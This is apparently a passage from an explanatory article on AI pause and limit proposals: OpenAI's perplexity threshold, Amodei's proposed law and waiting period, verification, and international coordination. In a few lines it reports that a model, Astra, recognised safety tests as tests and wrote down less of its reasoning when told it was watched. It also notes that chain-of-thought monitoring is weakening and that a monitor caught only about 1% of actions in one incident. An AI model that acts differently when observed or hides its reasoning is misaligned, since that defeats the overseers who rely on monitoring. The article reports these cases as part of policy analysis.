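On 22 November Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a measure that could provide a stopping point. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that labs compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A language model works through text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on be the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Over *N* tokens, its log-perplexity is

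−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*N*, with *n* = *N*.

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means that predicting the next token is, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. The table gives OpenAI's published log-perplexities, measured on the company's own computer code. The middle columns convert them to perplexities, assuming the usual natural logarithms.

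| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | Abilities OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| One of these, tried on open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking proofs |
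| Expected next stage | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki wants labs to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. They would then agree on the next limit. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read the reasoning that a model writes down. That method is already becoming less reliable. Rodriguez recounts that Astra identified about half of its safety tests as tests, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading.

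He also thinks the matter is urgent. OpenAI's models had suddenly begun solving one open mathematical problem after another, and he thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027. He doubts that alignment and monitoring would improve fast enough to keep up.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* describes the plan as one company's proposal and reports finding no sign that any other developer has agreed to it.

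Pachocki concedes four weaknesses in perplexity as a measure. Labs use different training data and test material, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about. It does not capture advances made outside pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, because some text is inherently unpredictable, and near that minimum a tiny change in the score could mean a large gain in ability.

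Models are harder to compare when they divide text into tokens differently, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Suppose two models give the same probability to a whole file, and the negative logarithm of that probability is 900. A model that splits the file into 1,000 tokens scores 0.90 per token, while one that splits it into 1,200 scores 0.75. If labs had to stop when a model scored below 0.80, only the second model's lab would have to stop, although its model predicts the file no better. Labs could correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens, but their training data would still differ.

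Perplexity's more serious flaw is that it leaves out later training. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, even though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit agreed in 2023 and set slightly better than GPT-4's score would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025. Pachocki does say that other measurements should accompany perplexity, and the limit would depend heavily on them. A perplexity limit still has an advantage over a limit on computing power, as a METR employee argued in a personal capacity, because labs keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computing power.

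Even a perfectly comparable score would measure capability, not danger. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, so a lab cannot convert a score of 0.70 into a probability of harm. This unpredictability is also part of his case for a limit, because a lab can test only for dangers it has thought of but can use a general measure of ability to judge when surprises are likely.

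Eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first would limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, though the limit could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman would keep a limit even for perfectly aligned AI, since people might be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. The second would require a lab to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, starting with evidence that people can still monitor its models. OpenAI had paused in September without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards, and the two want shared rules so that caution does not put a lab at a disadvantage. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*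 objects that Altman and Brockman name nobody to verify compliance and no penalty for a breach.

### Amodei's proposed law

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed that the government set rules for AI modeled on aircraft regulation. Qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could then block the model's deployment, but the lab would already have trained it.

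His November proposal would apply earlier, requiring companies to complete a risk assessment each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and evaluators embedded in the companies would check their practices. If a training run or internal use posed "an unacceptable risk to the public", the government could block it through a defined administrative process.

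This is close to a conditional pause, but the burden of proof is different. The lab has to assess the risk, and the government apparently has to find it unacceptable to stop the work. If the assessment didn't clearly show whether the risk was acceptable, whether the work could continue would depend on the default set in law. Lifland supports the power to block, but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements given the state of risk assessment.

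Mowshowitz worries that companies could game the assessments. He points out that Anthropic already has one safety document for complying with California's law and another that it treats as its real policy. An auditor could compare an assessment with what staff do, but would need the authority to reject the assessment.

Amodei also proposes a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, before a lab could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to help improve future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from speeding up out of control. The wait would give people time to study each model before it helped build the next. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’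 on AI improving itself* reports that Anthropic's own wait is only 14 days.

Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small. If it applied only to significant improvements, a lab might avoid it by improving its models in small steps. Ten successive gains of 3% compound to 34%, and perhaps none would count as significant. To prevent this, a law would need to require that each model be compared with the last one that completed the wait.

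Unless the agency extends it, the waiting period ends on a fixed date, whatever people have learned by then.

### Which of these would require confidence in safety?

The table compares the proposals that would make labs stop or wait.

| Proposal | What triggers it | Condition for going on | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coordinated Pausing* | A model fails dangerous capability evaluations | Safety thresholds, not yet defined | The labs, an auditor or a regulator | Criticism, a contract claim or a fine |
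| Pachocki's limit | A score for perplexity and other measurements | A milestone in monitoring | Not named | Not stated |
| Altman and Brockman's principles | Successive capability thresholds | Demonstrated safeguards | Not named | Not stated |
| Amodei's power to block | Training or internal use of a new frontier model | No unacceptable risk | Government or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | The government can block the work |
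| Amodei's waiting period | A significantly more capable model | 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides | A qualified agency | Not stated |

None of them asks a lab for an upper bound on the probability of harm or a stated level of confidence in that bound. Pachocki would quantify capability, and Amodei's most precise figure is a number of days. Whoever interprets "sufficient" safeguards and "unacceptable" risk could make them as strict as any limit in this debate or as loose as the labs' existing policies.

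Pachocki's milestone would be the easiest of these conditions to turn into a safety figure. Labs might agree not to go below 0.70 until an independent tester had hidden 3,000 harmful actions among a model's ordinary ones and the monitor had caught them all. By the rule of three, this would show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most 1 in 1,000 harmful actions, if the hidden actions were independent and resembled real ones. The test would be hard to pass, since one of Anthropic's monitors caught only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident. The miss rate would be one of the numbers needed to bound the risk of a catastrophe, but it would not be enough alone.

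Lifland would rather cap the computing power that labs spend on AI research than block models until safety improves. A regulator could enforce a cap without judging any argument about safety, which is an advantage while those arguments are weak. But a cap holds back harmless experiments along with dangerous ones, and it loosens as labs learn to do more with the same computing power. If that efficiency doubled each year, a fixed cap would allow eight times as much research after three years.

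### Could a lab train in secret?

A shared limit helps a careful lab only if the lab can trust the others to keep to it. The New Indian Express points out that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Amodei's model for a speed limit is SALT, the arms talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. Countries can count each other's missiles by satellite, but nobody can tell from outside whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

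Training a frontier model takes a great many chips, which inspectors can count. If inspectors knew where the chips were, they could ask each data centre's operator to account for their use. This works better for large pretraining runs than for small experiments, and it would miss chips that a country had acquired secretly.

Someone has to look inside a lab to find out what its chips are doing. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. Suppose they have a 5% chance each day of noticing a forbidden run. They would have a 99% chance of catching a run that lasted 90 days (1 − 0.95⁹⁰), but only a 51% chance of catching one that lasted 14 days. They would have almost no chance of catching a run at a site they didn't know about.

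Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors governments place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors are effective only because governments back them with serious penalties. The release of Astra illustrates the point. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

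Imperfect verification can still be useful. In the earlier example of two labs, the total risk was 13% without a pause and 6.5% with a joint one. If the rival secretly kept training, its own risk would stay at 20%, and its chance of finishing first might double to 60%. The total risk would then be 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20%, or 14%. Agreeing to pause would therefore reduce the expected risk if the chance of cheating was below about 87%. If the rival's risk were 50% instead of 20%, and a genuine pause would halve it, that threshold would fall to about 52%. A careful lab can therefore agree to pause with a fair amount of doubt about whether a rival much like itself will comply, but it needs better evidence that a reckless one will.

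### Those outside the agreement

A voluntary agreement covers only the companies that sign it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, among those who attended the White House meeting without signing. An American law would bind every lab in the country, but not those in China.

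How much this matters depends on how long the slowdown has to last. Suppose American labs are eight months ahead, and a law halves their speed while Chinese labs continue at the same pace. Chinese labs would catch up after 16 months, and American labs would make eight months' worth of progress in that time. The slowdown would therefore give American labs eight extra months, less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, which no American lead would cover. The lead might last longer if Chinese labs depend on copying American models, or disappear sooner if they don't and the law stops American progress completely.

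Lifland therefore proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing. His group's *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a joint pause of a couple of years with elaborate checks against cheating. Semafor's *View* compared the plan's picture of world leaders setting aside politics and greed to a fairy tale.

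Amodei would begin with more limited coordination. The New Indian Express describes four possible levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Governments could agree on the lower levels without much trust in each other. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed an American plan for a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The hotline would also give each side some evidence about the dangers the other had seen.

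The model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute includes an outcome called Trust, in which both players would rather pause but each fears that the other will cheat. Better verification could solve that problem, but it would not help in the outcome called Subversion, where the follower wants to overtake the leader. Amodei's export controls on chips are meant for such a follower, but they may also make China less willing to negotiate. Alberto quotes a response in the Chinese newspaper Global Times that called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

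### Would the leading labs gain from the rules?

Some critics suspect the same motive at home. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that labs with large legal teams would help write the rules and then shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker. The economist George Stigler argued decades ago that industries usually capture the regulation meant to control them. Mint remarks that any market leader might like its competitors to stop trying to catch up.

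Leading labs' chances of gaining from a shared limit depend on the kind of rule. A fixed capability limit hurts the leader first. If labs agreed to stop at a log-perplexity of 0.70, a leader at 0.72 would soon have to wait, while a rival at 0.80 could keep going until it caught up. A waiting period is also hardest on the lab with the most capable new model.

Compliance costs favour large companies more clearly. A $20 million assessment would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earned $20 billion a year, but all the money of a start-up that had raised $20 million. Amodei's June proposal would spare most small companies by covering only models above a threshold of computing power, and OpenAI's 2023 proposal made a similar exception. A start-up that wanted to build a frontier model would still have to pay. This cost is hard to avoid if its model could cause the same catastrophe as a large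 company's, although the government could pay for the tests.

Another possible advantage is that an independent body could control the measurements. OpenAI calculates its perplexity scores on private code, so outsiders cannot check them. If a shared limit were based on perplexity scores, the independent body could keep its own secret collection of text and test every lab's models on it.

Karpf thinks Amodei's moral concerns and his financial interests cannot be aligned, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. This is a good reason to keep companies from writing or enforcing the limits, but a much weaker reason to have no limits. Some of what Amodei wants would also inconvenience Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei would let states pass stricter laws than the federal one and would keep companies liable for harm they carelessly cause, even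 if they complied with the regulations.

Le Pogam also objects to the regulator, because Amodei writes at length about how to align AI but not about how to align the officials who could switch it off. A government might block a run to punish a company it disliked, or approve one to help a friend. In his June essay, Amodei proposes restricting the power to four kinds of risk and adding protections against political favouritism. A published limit on risk would also protect against favouritism, because officials who stopped one lab at an estimated risk of 1 in a million and let another continue at 1 in 10,000 would have to explain the difference.
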